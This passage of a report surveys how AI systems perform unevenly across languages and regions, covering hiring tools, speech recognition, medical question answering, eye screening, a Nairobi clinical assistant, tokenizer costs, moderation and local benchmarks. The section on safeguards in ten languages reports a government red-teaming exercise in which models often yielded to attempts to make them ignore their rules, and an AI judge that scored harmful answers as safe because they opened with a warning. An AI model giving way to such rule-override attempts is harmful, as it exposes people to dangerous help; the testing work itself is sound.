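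Leaving the final choice to a person may not help. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people picked job candidates with advice from a simulated language model. When the advice was biased, their choices tended to show the same bias.

The hiring platform pymetrics screens job seekers with its own assessments. In *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*, the journalist Ryan General (2026) describes a Stanford-led study of real applications from US job seekers on the platform. The study calculated that roughly 29,000 more applications from Asian job seekers would have advanced if each position had selected them at the same rate as its most-selected racial group. Earlier audits had found no significant racial disparity because they pooled the results for different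 positions.

A hypothetical example shows how pooling can hide a gap:

| | Group X: applied | Group X: selected | Group Y: applied | Group Y: selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 40 | 32 (80%) | 80 | 48 (60%) |
| Job 2 | 60 | 18 (30%) | 20 | 3 (15%) |
| Both jobs | 100 | 50 (50%) | 100 | 51 (51%) |

Group Y does worse in both jobs but slightly better overall, because most of its members applied for the job that was easier to get. An auditor who saw only the bottom row would approve the tool. This fault can be found by measuring better, as expected on the defect view, but somebody outside the company needs access to the results for each job.

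### What speech software mishears

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

Suppose a doctor says "take one tablet twice a day" and the software writes "take nine tablets a day". It has changed two of the six words and dropped another, which gives a word error rate of 50%. The formula gives the errors "nine" and "tablets" equal weight, although only "nine" could poison the patient. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds enough words that were never spoken.

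On standard English tests, error rates are often below 5%. The table gives recent results for eight other languages. The African figures come from *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026), which compared Google's Gemini 3 Flash with Sahara-v2, a model built for African speech. The Indian figures come from *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026), which tested Gemini 3 Pro and Sarvam Audio, from the Indian company Sarvam AI, on unscripted phone conversations. The two tests use different recordings and scoring rules, so the African and Indian rows cannot be compared.

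| Word error rate (%) | Gemini | Regional model |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| Amharic | 24.9 | 25.3 |
| Yoruba | 29.6 | 27.1 |
| Igbo | 42.5 | 28.7 |
| Hindi | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Bhojpuri | 18.4 | 20.9 |
| Malayalam | 21.7 | 18.9 |
| Maithili | 25.6 | 24.8 |

Gemini and the regional model do badly on mostly the same languages, which points to a common cause such as scarce recordings. Regional development still helped on average: Sahara-v2 had an error rate of 23.8% across 14 African languages, against 32.1% for Gemini. However, Awobade and colleagues work for Intron Health, which makes Sahara-v2, and they looked for faulty recordings among those on which their best model did unusually badly. They listened to each suspect clip before removing it, but this method still finds more of the faulty clips that raised their best model's error rate than of those that raised its rivals' error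 rates.

Names and numbers are sources of error even for the best systems. In sentences that contained a number, Sahara-v2 got about one word in five wrong. For a farmer dictating a mobile payment, the amount is the most important part of the sentence to get right.

Speech recognition accuracy also varies widely among speakers of English. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) reports average error rates as low as 12 to 18% for Kenyan and Ugandan speakers, and two to three times as high for West and North African accents. In *Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents*, the accuracy of Siri and Google Assistant varied with the speaker's first language, but human raters' understanding did not.

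Many speech systems have to identify the language before they can recognise any words, and this first step can fail. *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification* (2026) reports that one identifier covering many languages recognised only 14% of clips in a collection of Indian English as English. It often mistook the speech for an Indian language, such as Punjabi or Telugu. A phone service that relied on this identifier could answer an English-speaking caller in a language she does not know.

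### Districts, schooling and income

A single score for each language hides differences between its speakers. *Voice of India* covers 36,691 people and 15 languages. Average error rates ranged from about 4% in Nainital, in the Hindi-speaking north, to 44% in Mannarakkat, in the south. Chhattisgarhi speakers living in Tamil Nadu had error rates of 55 to 65%, but these figures must come from a small sample, because the test included only 349 Chhattisgarhi speakers in total.

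Error rates differed little by income. The software made slightly more errors for richer speakers, possibly because they mix more English into their speech. This counts against the idea that software always serves poorer people worse, but the contributors recorded themselves through an online platform, which excluded people without a phone or an internet connection. The researchers also used automatic language identification to discard mislabelled clips. Such software often misjudges accented speech, so it may have discarded clips from some of the people whom speech recognition serves worst.

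Recruiters in the field can reach people whom an online platform misses. Bhogale, Anand and colleagues (2026) recorded 5,099 speakers across 356 districts and 22 languages for *Vimarsha*. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was more than five points higher for people with no schooling than for graduates, but the other leading models showed little or no gap on the same recordings. The speech of people without schooling is therefore not inherently harder to recognise. Some of the researchers work for Sarvam AI, and others belong to the institute behind IndicConformer, the model that did best, so an independent repeat would be useful.

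Noise affects accuracy as much as who is speaking does. The two best systems had average error rates of about 10 to 15% on the field recordings and 27 to 34% on difficult clips from online videos. Someone who tests the software in a quiet room will overestimate how well it works in a noisy market.

More data can fix some of these faults. In *AfriSpeech-200* (2023), three commercial systems had error rates of 36 to 58% on English spoken with a Yoruba accent. The researchers trained the open model Whisper further on African-accented English and reduced its rate from 32.7% to 21.8%. The same training slightly raised the error rate for Zulu and Setswana accents, which had far fewer examples. *AfriVox* (2026) reported cutting error rates for three Nigerian languages by up to 54% with further training.

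Allison Koenecke, who studies bias in speech recognition, told Axios for *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) that collecting more data will not solve the problem on its own. The same article describes hospitals, schools and courts using speech software to make records. People affected by these records may never see them, and so may be unable to correct the software's errors.

### Medical questions from African doctors

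Most tests of medical knowledge draw on sources from outside Africa, such as the US licensing exam. *AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) contains 15,275 questions and prompts in English, supplied by 621 contributors from 16 African countries and covering 32 medical specialties. The researchers told contributors to use African sources and avoid American exam material. They then tested 30 models.

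The best model, GPT-4o, answered 79% of the experts' multiple-choice questions correctly, nearly nine percentage points below its score on the American exam. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped by less than six points and Gemma 2B, a very small model, by more than 15.

Local knowledge could explain part of the drop. A rash looks different on dark skin, for example, and the best available treatment depends on which drugs a clinic has. But the African questions may also have been harder. Trainees wrote most of the questions that mentioned an African place, and models did relatively well on those. They did worse on questions from experts. As with *MultiLoKo*, testing people on the same questions would help show whether the African ones were harder.

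In blind ratings, members of the public preferred the models' answers to those of clinicians. They rated the answers for relevance, helpfulness and suitability to local conditions but were told not to judge correctness, so a fluent answer with the wrong dose could still have scored well.

These models are now old, and newer ones score higher on medical tests generally. Model size may still matter for clinics with poor internet connections, because models small enough to run on local equipment mostly scored between 40 and 60%. Models specialised in medicine did worse than general ones of similar size.

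The questions are all in English, so they cannot show whether a patient who asks in Hausa gets equally good advice. The earlier finding that models recommend therapy more often in English than in Chinese suggests that researchers should check. They could give a model the same symptoms in each language and have local doctors mark the answers for accuracy and dangerous omissions.

### Eye screening in Thailand

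Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if nobody catches the damage early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retina specialists. Google had built a model that detects this damage in photographs of the back of the eye.

The developers did test the model on Thai patients. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared it with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, but the researchers used only images clear enough to grade.

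Beede, Baylor and colleagues then watched and interviewed nurses in 11 Thai clinics that used the model (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). Nurses often took the photographs in rooms that were not dark enough, and the system rejected about a fifth of the images. Slow internet connections delayed results. A rejected photograph could also lead to a referral, which meant a trip to a hospital for someone whose eyes might be healthy.

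Before the model was introduced, nurses made a first assessment of the images and sent them to an ophthalmologist. Beede and colleagues report that nurses varied in how well they could read the images. The old system therefore had faults too, and a model that gave same-day answers could have been a large improvement.

Later results were better. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 patients in the national programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The model was 94.7% accurate in detecting sight-threatening disease, and specialists checked every image as a precaution. Accuracy alone can make a screening tool look better than it is, since a program that classified everyone as healthy would be 90% accurate if one patient in ten had the disease. The study also measured the share of sick patients and the share of healthy patients that the model classified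 correctly, which are a better guide.

Each view explains part of what happened. The model could already read good photographs of Thai eyes, and more of them would not have fixed the lighting or the internet connection. Selbst and colleagues would call this a framing trap, because the original test covered the software but not the clinic. Engineers could still help, for instance by making the model work with darker photographs or without a connection, but they needed the nurses to tell them which fixes mattered.

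### An assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

In Kenya, clinical officers, who complete three years of training and a one-year internship, provide much of the primary care. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built an assistant called AI Consult that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinical officers' work. It reads the notes as the clinician completes each part of the record, then shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern or a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red warning but makes the final decision.

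*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI assistant across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians checked notes from the visits for errors. The study reports the relative reduction in errors and the number of visits needed to prevent one error. Dividing 1 by that number gives the absolute reduction, and dividing the absolute reduction by the relative reduction gives the approximate error rate without AI.

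| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error prevented | Approximate error rate, without → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 | 28% → 19% |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 27.8 | 36% → 32% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% → 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% → 48% |

The assistant prevented many errors, but many more remained. Some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care, because the physicians judged written records and the assistant prompts clinicians to fill in missing details. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. When the clinics phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

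*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a stricter test, a randomised trial in 2025 that assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the assistant and followed 9,691 patients. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The medical news service ReachMD reports that documentation and treatment planning improved and antibiotic-related costs were lower.

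With so few failures, the assistant might have prevented a fifth of them, or caused some, without even a trial of this size detecting it. If the two groups were about equal in size, chance could move the difference between them by roughly half a percentage point in either direction, and differences between clinicians would add to that. Two weeks is also too short to show benefits such as the one a clinical officer described to Michigan Public (2026). The assistant helped her catch signs of a heart defect in an infant, which she says she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

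Penda's staff had to make many changes to how the model was used before it was useful. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button for advice and did so in only about 60% of visits, so Penda made the checks automatic. It tried running them when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse. Staff moved the checks earlier, made the red warnings rarer and added Kenyan treatment guidelines to the model's instructions. They also chose a fast model over a more thorough one, because late advice was no use.

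Korom and colleagues found a larger effect after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool. This fits the structural view's prediction that people do better when those affected have a say, though nobody tested an assistant designed without the clinicians for comparison. The result fits less well with the idea that foreign ownership decides everything, because OpenAI owned the model but Penda, a Kenyan health provider, chose what it should check, when it should interrupt and who would make the final decision.

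### Better than the alternative?

GPT-4o did worse on African medical questions than on American ones, yet it helped Kenyan clinicians to make better decisions. A performance gap and a benefit can exist together because they are answers to different comparisons. Imagine a screening tool in two clinics:

| | Missed cases per 100 without the tool | Missed cases per 100 with the tool | Extra cases caught |
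|---|---|---|---|
| City hospital with specialists | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Rural clinic without them | 40 | 15 | 25 |

The tool misses three times as many cases in the rural clinic as in the city, but rural patients gain five times as much from it, so withdrawing it until the gap closed would hurt them most. Leaving the gap in place would also harm them, because ten more people in every hundred would be diagnosed if the tool worked as well for them as for city patients.

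Comparing an AI assistant with no system at all also sets a low standard. Before Penda used language models, it added simple reminders to its computer records and ran other programmes to improve care. Within 12 months, its clinicians' adherence to treatment guidelines rose from 40%, the national baseline, to over 90%. A health ministry should therefore compare an AI assistant with what the same money would buy in reminders, training or laboratory equipment, as well as with doing nothing.

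Hiring differs from medicine because one applicant's gain is usually another's loss. A patient in Nairobi can benefit from a model even if it works better in Boston. But if a hiring tool ranks Nigerian speakers too low, other people get the jobs, no matter how much time the employer saves.

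## Price, safety protections and moderation in different languages

A model could answer questions equally well in Amharic and English and still cost an Ethiopian clinic several times as much to use in Amharic. Accuracy scores do not show this difference in price, whether a chatbot's safeguards work in Amharic, or whether social media companies can recognise abuse written in it.

### Why the same sentence costs more

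Companies that sell access to language models usually charge developers by the token, both for the text they send and for the text the model writes. The number of tokens depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a training collection, makes that pair a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. If the collection is mostly English, most of the new tokens will be pieces of English words. Amharic and Tamil are also at a disadvantage because each of their characters takes up three bytes, while an English letter takes up one.

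Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, compared translations of the same 2,000 sentences. They divided the number of tokens in each language by the number in English and called the result the premium. With the tokenizer that ChatGPT and GPT-4 used at the time, the premium was 1.6 for Italian, 3.0 for Arabic and 15 for Shan, a language of Myanmar. "Have a great day!" took five tokens in English and nine in Italian, while one Shan word for "you" took nine on its own.

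*Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) estimated that a ChatGPT user in Telugu would pay about five times as much as an English user for the same work. Including a worked example improved results in most other languages, but most news articles in Telugu and Amharic left no room for one within the model's 4,096-token limit. Speakers of the more expensive languages also tended to live where people could least afford the service.

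OpenAI has since changed its tokenizer. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much this helped, and compared it with the tokenizer of Meta's open model Llama 3:

| Premium (English = 1) | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.83 | 1.59 | 2.56 |
| Bengali | 5.89 | 1.72 | 5.85 |
| Telugu | 8.44 | 1.96 | 8.44 |
| Shan | 15.33 | 8.10 | 15.13 |

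Amharic still had a premium of 5.91 with GPT-4o's tokenizer, which OpenAI kept for its GPT-5 models. The premium depends as much on the company as on the language. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) found that Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, had a premium of 2.4 with Google's Gemma 3 and 14.3 with the tokenizer of the French company Mistral. Western languages do not always have the lowest premiums. French needed 31% to 58% more tokens than English on the seven tokenizers Serval tested, and more than Chinese on six of them.

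The premium depends on the text. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) reports that, with GPT-4o's tokenizer, Yoruba had a premium of 3.1 on a human rights declaration but 2.4 on programming lessons that kept some English terms. A very low premium can be misleading. Churchill and Skiena report that Google's older T5 model needs less than a third as many tokens for Chinese as for English, but T5 replaces characters it does not know with a single "unknown" token, so it has probably lost much of the Chinese text.

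### A language that needs three times the tokens

Suppose a company charges $2 per million input tokens for a model that can process up to 120,000 tokens at once (its context window). A clinic wants to use the model to read medical reports in English and in a language with a premium of 3, meaning the same text takes three times as many tokens as it does in English.

| | English | Language with a premium of 3 |
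|---|---|---|
| Tokens in one report | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Price of reading one report | 1 cent | 3 cents |
| Price of reading a million reports | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Reports that fit in the context window | 24 | 8 |

The gap in price between languages can be wider than the gap in tokens. Serval notes that Google charged $2 per million input tokens for its Gemini 3.1 Pro model for inputs up to 200,000 tokens, and $4 per million for longer inputs. If a chatbot rereads the whole conversation at every turn, and each turn adds 5,000 tokens in English or 15,000 in another language, the conversation reaches the higher price at turn 41 in English and turn 14 in the other language. From turn 14 to turn 40, the input for each turn costs six times as much in the other language. Developers can reduce these costs by storing the parts of a conversation that the model has already processed.

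Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, estimated that sending 1,000 short programming questions to GPT-4o cost 18 cents more in Yoruba than in English, a difference a single user might hardly notice. The loss of working space was larger, since a context window of 128,000 tokens held only as much Yoruba text as would take 54,000 tokens in English. They used machine translations for the Yoruba text, so these figures are rough.

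Roy and colleagues found that Bengali took about 4.5 times as many tokens as English on two free, open models that a school could run offline, compared with 1.56 times as many on GPT-4o. The school would avoid paying by the token, but its pupils would still wait longer for answers in Bengali, and a lesson would fill the model's context window sooner.

### Can engineers remove the premium?

In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) built separate tokenizers for 97 languages using equal amounts of training text and the same vocabulary size, but the number of tokens needed for the same content still varied widely. One reason is that languages differ in how often they put spaces between words, and most tokenizers cannot form a token that crosses a space. Allowing such tokens reduced the differences, as did choosing a suitable vocabulary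 size for each language.

In *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025) changed the tokenization method. At each step, their version finds the language that currently needs the most tokens for the same content and adds that language's most common pair to the vocabulary. This applies the idea of worst-group training to tokenizers. The new method reduced inequality between languages by up to 89%, and models trained with it did about as well as others on 12 multilingual benchmarks. The experiments covered at most 60 languages, so they do not show how the method would perform with several hundred.

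A tokenizer's vocabulary has limited room, so making it more efficient for one language can make it less efficient for another. In one of Serval's experiments, raising the French share of a tokenizer's training text from 0 to 25% cut the French premium from about 1.8 to 1.17. Raising the share further to 75% reduced the French token count by only another 2.3% and increased the English count by 3.8%. Serval's own French tokenizer, which had no Spanish or German in its training text, needed 30% more tokens than Mistral's for Spanish and 38% more for German.

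Developers cannot easily replace the tokenizer of a finished model, because the model was trained on those particular tokens. When Serval added 24,269 French tokens to the tokenizer of the Chinese model Qwen3, the French premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43. Churchill and Skiena added tokens for whole characters to a small Llama model without retraining it. The model's internal states were often similar whether the text was encoded with the new tokens or the old ones, but the study did not compare the quality of its answers.

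The price gap is mostly an engineering problem with a known solution, as the fall in the Telugu premium shows. Amharic still costs almost six times as much as English, though tens of millions of people speak it, and that gap depends more on what companies choose to optimise. Companies could also immediately charge less per token for such languages, which would fix the price, but users would still get slower answers and a smaller working space.

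### Safeguards in ten languages

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and often add separate filters that check users' prompts and the chatbots' replies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, acknowledges in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training rarely takes place outside English, and then only in a handful of well-resourced languages.

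Government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK jointly tested the safety of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how they translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to make a model ignore its rules. Human reviewers then judged whether each answer was both safe and relevant.

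On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%, but the report does not identify which was which. The rates for most other languages were slightly lower than for English, but all were within about 10 to 15 points of it. Safeguards were weakest against attempts to make the models ignore their rules, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean or Kiswahili.

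Japanese has plenty of web text, so a shortage of data cannot be the whole explanation. A model can evidently learn a language well without learning to apply its safety rules in that language. The models did not always do best in English either. On privacy, their English answers were 8 and 14 points less acceptable than those in their best other language.

Safety tests are scarce in most languages, and the answers are hard to mark reliably. An AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning but then helped anyway, which the judge rated as safe because of the warning. A developer who relied on this judge would overestimate how safe the model was.

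Translated prompts caused problems too. One concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", which has expired in Canada, where the Cantonese reviewers worked. An answer may also be harmless only because it is useless. In Telugu, for example, one model replied to a question about a Japanese family with an incoherent mixture of Telugu and English that included the life story of the actress Reese Witherspoon.

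Both models are now old, and most results come from a single run with few reviewers per language. The tests show that a model that behaves well in English may not behave well in other languages, but they do not show how large the gap is in current chatbots. The Frontier Model Forum adds that it is unclear whether failures come from the models or from the filters around them, and recommends testing the two separately. The distinction matters because a company can replace a filter without retraining the model.

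The forum proposes dividing languages into tiers, with full testing for the most important, basic testing for others and a minimum level of safety for the rest. This is a decision about spending as much as engineering, because each test needs native speakers who also understand the danger in question, and for many languages few such people exist. Companies still have a selfish reason to pay for the testing, because someone could misuse a model in any language to harm people in another country, whereas a high token price in Shan mainly hurts Shan speakers.

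### Which African languages are ready for safety tests?

Azime and colleagues, writing for the African-language research network Masakhane, sorted the continent's languages by how ready they are for safety benchmarks.

| Category | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully ready | 15 | Hausa, Swahili, Amharic, Yoruba, Nigerian Pidgin |
| Mostly ready | 10 | Xhosa, Twi, Tswana, Tunisian Arabic |
| Emerging | 33 | Wolof, Tigrinya, Lingala, Moroccan Arabic |
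| Foundational support needed | All others | Tigré, Wolaytta |

The categories were based on how much web text a language has, how well Google's Gemini translates into it, how many people speak it, and whether a country where it is spoken has a national AI policy. Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries had such a policy. Languages missing from FLORES-200, a widely used set of translated sentences, went into the last category automatically, except for Nigerian Pidgin. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, so well over 1,900 fall into that category.

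"Fully ready" means that researchers could build a good safety test in the language, not that chatbots are safe in it. Northern and Southern Sotho are both in the top category, but when Azime and colleagues prompted GPT-4o in various African languages, it often failed to reply in Sotho or switched to English. If funders start with the languages that are most ready, speakers of the languages that models handle worst will wait longest for safety tests. Azime and colleagues therefore also call for governments to fund language data and for communities to take charge of collecting it.

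### Who moderates a post in Quechua?

Social media companies use AI tools and human moderators to decide which posts to remove. They reveal little about how this works, so researchers depend heavily on the people involved for information. For *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, spent 18 months studying moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. The researchers surveyed 562 frequent social media users and interviewed moderators, company representatives and activists, among others.

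Users complained both that hate speech stayed up and that harmless posts came down. These sound like opposite faults, and with any one filter, making it stricter reduces the first and increases the second. But a filter that understands a language poorly can be worse at both. Imagine a million posts in each of two languages, with 10,000 hateful posts in each:

| | Hateful posts removed | Harmless posts removed | Share of removals that are mistakes |
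|---|---|---|---|
| Good filter: catches 90% of hateful posts, removes 1% of harmless ones | 9,000 | 9,900 | 52% |
| Poor filter: catches 70%, removes 3% | 7,000 | 29,700 | 81% |

Tamil and Quechua speakers worried most about wrongful removals, and more often believed that companies wanted to silence them. Their reports show a loss of trust, which Iyer (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, also notes for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, but they cannot establish how often platforms wrongly remove posts or that anyone intended these mistakes. Many users changed letters or added emojis to get past the filters. Some Quechua speakers wrote in Quechua instead of Spanish because nobody seemed to be moderating it. That gave them more freedom, but it would also make it easier for others to abuse them in Quechua.

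Many of the mistakes begin with staffing. Elswah and colleagues found that four outsourcing companies, Teleperformance, Majorel, Sama and Concentrix, dominate moderation in these languages. Moderators were often overworked and underpaid, and spent long hours looking at disturbing material with little psychological support. Companies also commonly had moderators from one country review posts from a whole region. A Moroccan might have to judge a Tunisian post, although some words differ in meaning or connotation between the two dialects. A filter trained on those decisions will learn the moderators' mistakes.

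Most large platforms apply one set of rules worldwide. This helps them resist government pressure, but the rules don't account for local meanings. TikTok adapts some of its rules to each region, which can make it harder for users to challenge local norms that violate their rights. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, assigns moderators to posts in their native language. Its users were largely satisfied, though Elswah and colleagues doubt that the method would work for a much larger company.

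Better software would help with some of this. Researchers in these regions have collected examples in local dialects and built moderation tools, but many told Elswah and colleagues that technology companies ignored them. For *Think Outside the Data* (2025), Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha interviewed 22 AI experts who work on detecting harmful posts in the same four languages, and likewise found problems beyond the shortage of data. One is that such languages receive less investment than English and selected European languages, according to *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025), the Internet Society Foundation's article on the research it funded.

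A platform could measure how many of its moderation mistakes come from staffing by sending a random half of disputed Maghrebi posts to moderators who speak the author's dialect and the other half to its usual moderators, with the same rules and time per post. Independent speakers of each dialect would then check the decisions. If the moderators who spoke the author's dialect made far fewer mistakes, the platform could correct much of the problem by changing whom it hires and how it assigns posts, without waiting for a better model.

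## Tests written by and for the people who will use the system

Local speakers can improve content moderation, and they can also improve AI tests by deciding what to ask and judging the answers. They have little say in either when a test is translated. To involve them, researchers have collected questions from local exams, hired local experts to write new ones, or started by asking communities what they need from a chatbot.

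### Questions from local exams

INCLUDE, a benchmark from 2024, draws on about 197,000 multiple-choice questions in 44 languages from existing school, university and professional exams. Each question is kept in its original language, along with the examiners' answer. Software compares the model's choice with that answer, so nobody has to judge free text.

Building a test from existing exams is cheap, and the legal questions cover the law that applies where the exam takes place. But exams test what officials think candidates should know, which may have little to do with what people ask a chatbot. The questions also come with four possible answers, which a parent asking about a sick child would not provide. Exams are scarce in languages that schools don't teach in, however many people speak them. Past papers are often online, so the answers may be in models' training data, although the 2026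 benchmark audit found no clear sign of this for INCLUDE.

### Questions from local experts

Writing new questions avoids some of these problems. Native speakers wrote the MultiLoKo questions from Wikipedia pages popular in their language, which kept the questions local but limited them to subjects Wikipedia covers. For CulturalBench, people wrote questions about 45 regions with help from AI, aiming for ones that models would get wrong.

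OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a more elaborate process, in which 261 experts wrote and reviewed 2,278 questions on Indian culture and everyday life, from food to law. The questions are in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The experts included a Telugu screenwriter, a chess grandmaster and an architecture professor who studies the temples of Odisha.

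An expert writes each question in an Indian language she speaks natively. OpenAI then puts it to several of its own models and keeps it only if most of them fail. The expert adds an English translation, an ideal answer and a list of criteria, each worth a number of points. Other experts review the result, and she corrects it until they approve.

To score a model, OpenAI has another AI model check its answer against each criterion. Imagine a question in Odia about why many Hindu families in Odisha give up meat and fish in the month of Kartika. The marking might look like this:

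| Criterion | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the month's religious importance | 5 | 5 |
| Mentions that more people take part in the last five days | 4 | 0 |
| Does not claim that every family follows the custom | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 8 (67%) |

The missing four points are for a detail that someone from Odisha would probably know. A multiple-choice question could not give partial credit this way. But the AI grader still has to understand Odia, and OpenAI's announcement does not report how often the grader agrees with the experts.

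GPT-5 scored below 40% on IndQA when the test came out in November 2025, according to the news site Parameter. The score was low partly because OpenAI had removed questions that its models could answer. It is also a poor guide to current chatbots, because OpenAI has released several stronger models since then.

This filtering can distort comparisons too. Suppose two equally good models each fail 400 of 1,000 questions, and one model's failure on a question doesn't change the other's chance of failing it. On a test made up of the 400 questions that the first model failed, the first model scores 0% and the second about 60%. OpenAI's filter was less extreme, but the company acknowledges that it could put its own models at a disadvantage. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores between languages, because each language has different questions. IndQA is therefore best for tracking one company's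 models over time.

### Communities that choose the questions

An expert on temples may not know what a pregnant woman in a village wants to ask. Microsoft Research India and Karya, an organisation that offers paid digital work to people with few opportunities, involve ordinary speakers more closely in two projects.

The first, Pariksha, had native speakers judge models' answers. Sunayana Sitaram, who helped lead it at Microsoft, reports 90,000 human and 30,000 automated evaluations of 29 models in ten Indian languages. The table shows part of one leaderboard from *PARIKSHA* (2024). The scores, out of 5, combine language quality, usefulness and whether the answer contains made-up facts.

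| Model | Native speakers' score | AI judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.95 | 5.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.50 | 4.80 |
| AryaBhatta-GemmaGenZ | 4.20 | 4.05 |
| Aya-23 35B | 4.15 | 5.00 |
| GPT-4 | 4.10 | 4.95 |

The AI judge gave perfect marks to both GPT-4o and Aya-23, although the native speakers saw a clear difference between them. Much of the disagreement was over made-up facts, for which the speakers scored Aya-23 at 0.60 out of 1 and the judge gave it full marks. A developer who used only the AI judge would have seen nothing to fix. The results date from 2024. The small steps between scores suggest that each model answered only about 20 questions, so the exact order means little.

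Samiksha, the second project, gives communities a say before anyone writes a question. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot on health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The researchers first interviewed five Indian civil-society organisations that work on health, four of which already ran chatbots. The interviews covered what people ask, what could go wrong and what a good answer needs.

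The researchers turned this advice into instructions for 15 paid workers, all native speakers who regularly used chatbots. The workers wrote questions based on their own lives and concerns. Such questions often involve stigma, family pressure or a shortage of local services, which exam questions rarely cover. Three language models answered, and the workers rated the answers for clarity, helpfulness, completeness and accuracy, using criteria developed with the organisations. AI judges also rated the answers, and their scores were very consistent but bunched together. The workers' scores varied more and better reflected nuances of language and small factual differences.

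Some evidence suggests that local judges are worth the extra effort. Hamna and colleagues cite a study in which people from outside a region were more likely than locals to accept exaggerated or stereotyped pictures of it as representative.

Still, 15 people cannot represent all the speakers of three languages. They were 19 to 36 years old, and 14 of them had studied at university, so older people and those with little schooling were represented only through the organisations. The researchers chose the workers for their knowledge of language and culture, not medicine, so the workers can judge whether advice is clear and practical, but a clinician should check whether the dose is right. Sitaram reports that Samiksha has since grown to more than 20,000 data points in 11 languages, with 100,000 human evaluations.

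### Many languages or a good test in each

Tests that are closer to people's lives are harder to extend to other languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that the benchmarks covering the most languages relied most on translation and had the least local content, while the most valid ones covered few languages.

Even a large test has few questions on each topic once researchers divide it by language and subject. IndQA has an average of 190 questions per language, or about 19 for each of its ten subjects in each language. If answers were marked simply right or wrong, a score of 35% on 190 questions would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. On 19 questions the margin would be more than 20 points, too wide to tell whether a model had improved on Odia food or Tamil law.

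Sharing a method instead of a set of questions could ease the conflict. Hamna and colleagues present Samiksha as a template that people in other regions can follow. A team in Ghana could hold similar interviews and use the same rules for rating answers, but collect its own questions in Twi. Its scores would not be directly comparable with those in Hindi, but developers could still use them to find faults. A smaller set of matched questions could be used to compare results across languages.

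Without some coordination, local tests multiply and nobody can compare the results. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), no test of Indian languages has become a common standard among India's main developers. Even the two models that Sarvam AI released together in February 2026 have published scores on different sets of tests. Both have scores on IndiVibe, but only the smaller one has a score on MILU, a test of knowledge in Indian languages.

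### Pay, secrecy and upkeep

Samiksha's workers earned 10 rupees for writing or adapting a question and 20 rupees for rating an answer. At those rates, a test of three models in one language might cost:

| Task | Number | Cost (rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing questions | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Rating answers (three models, three raters per answer) | 9,000 | 180,000 |
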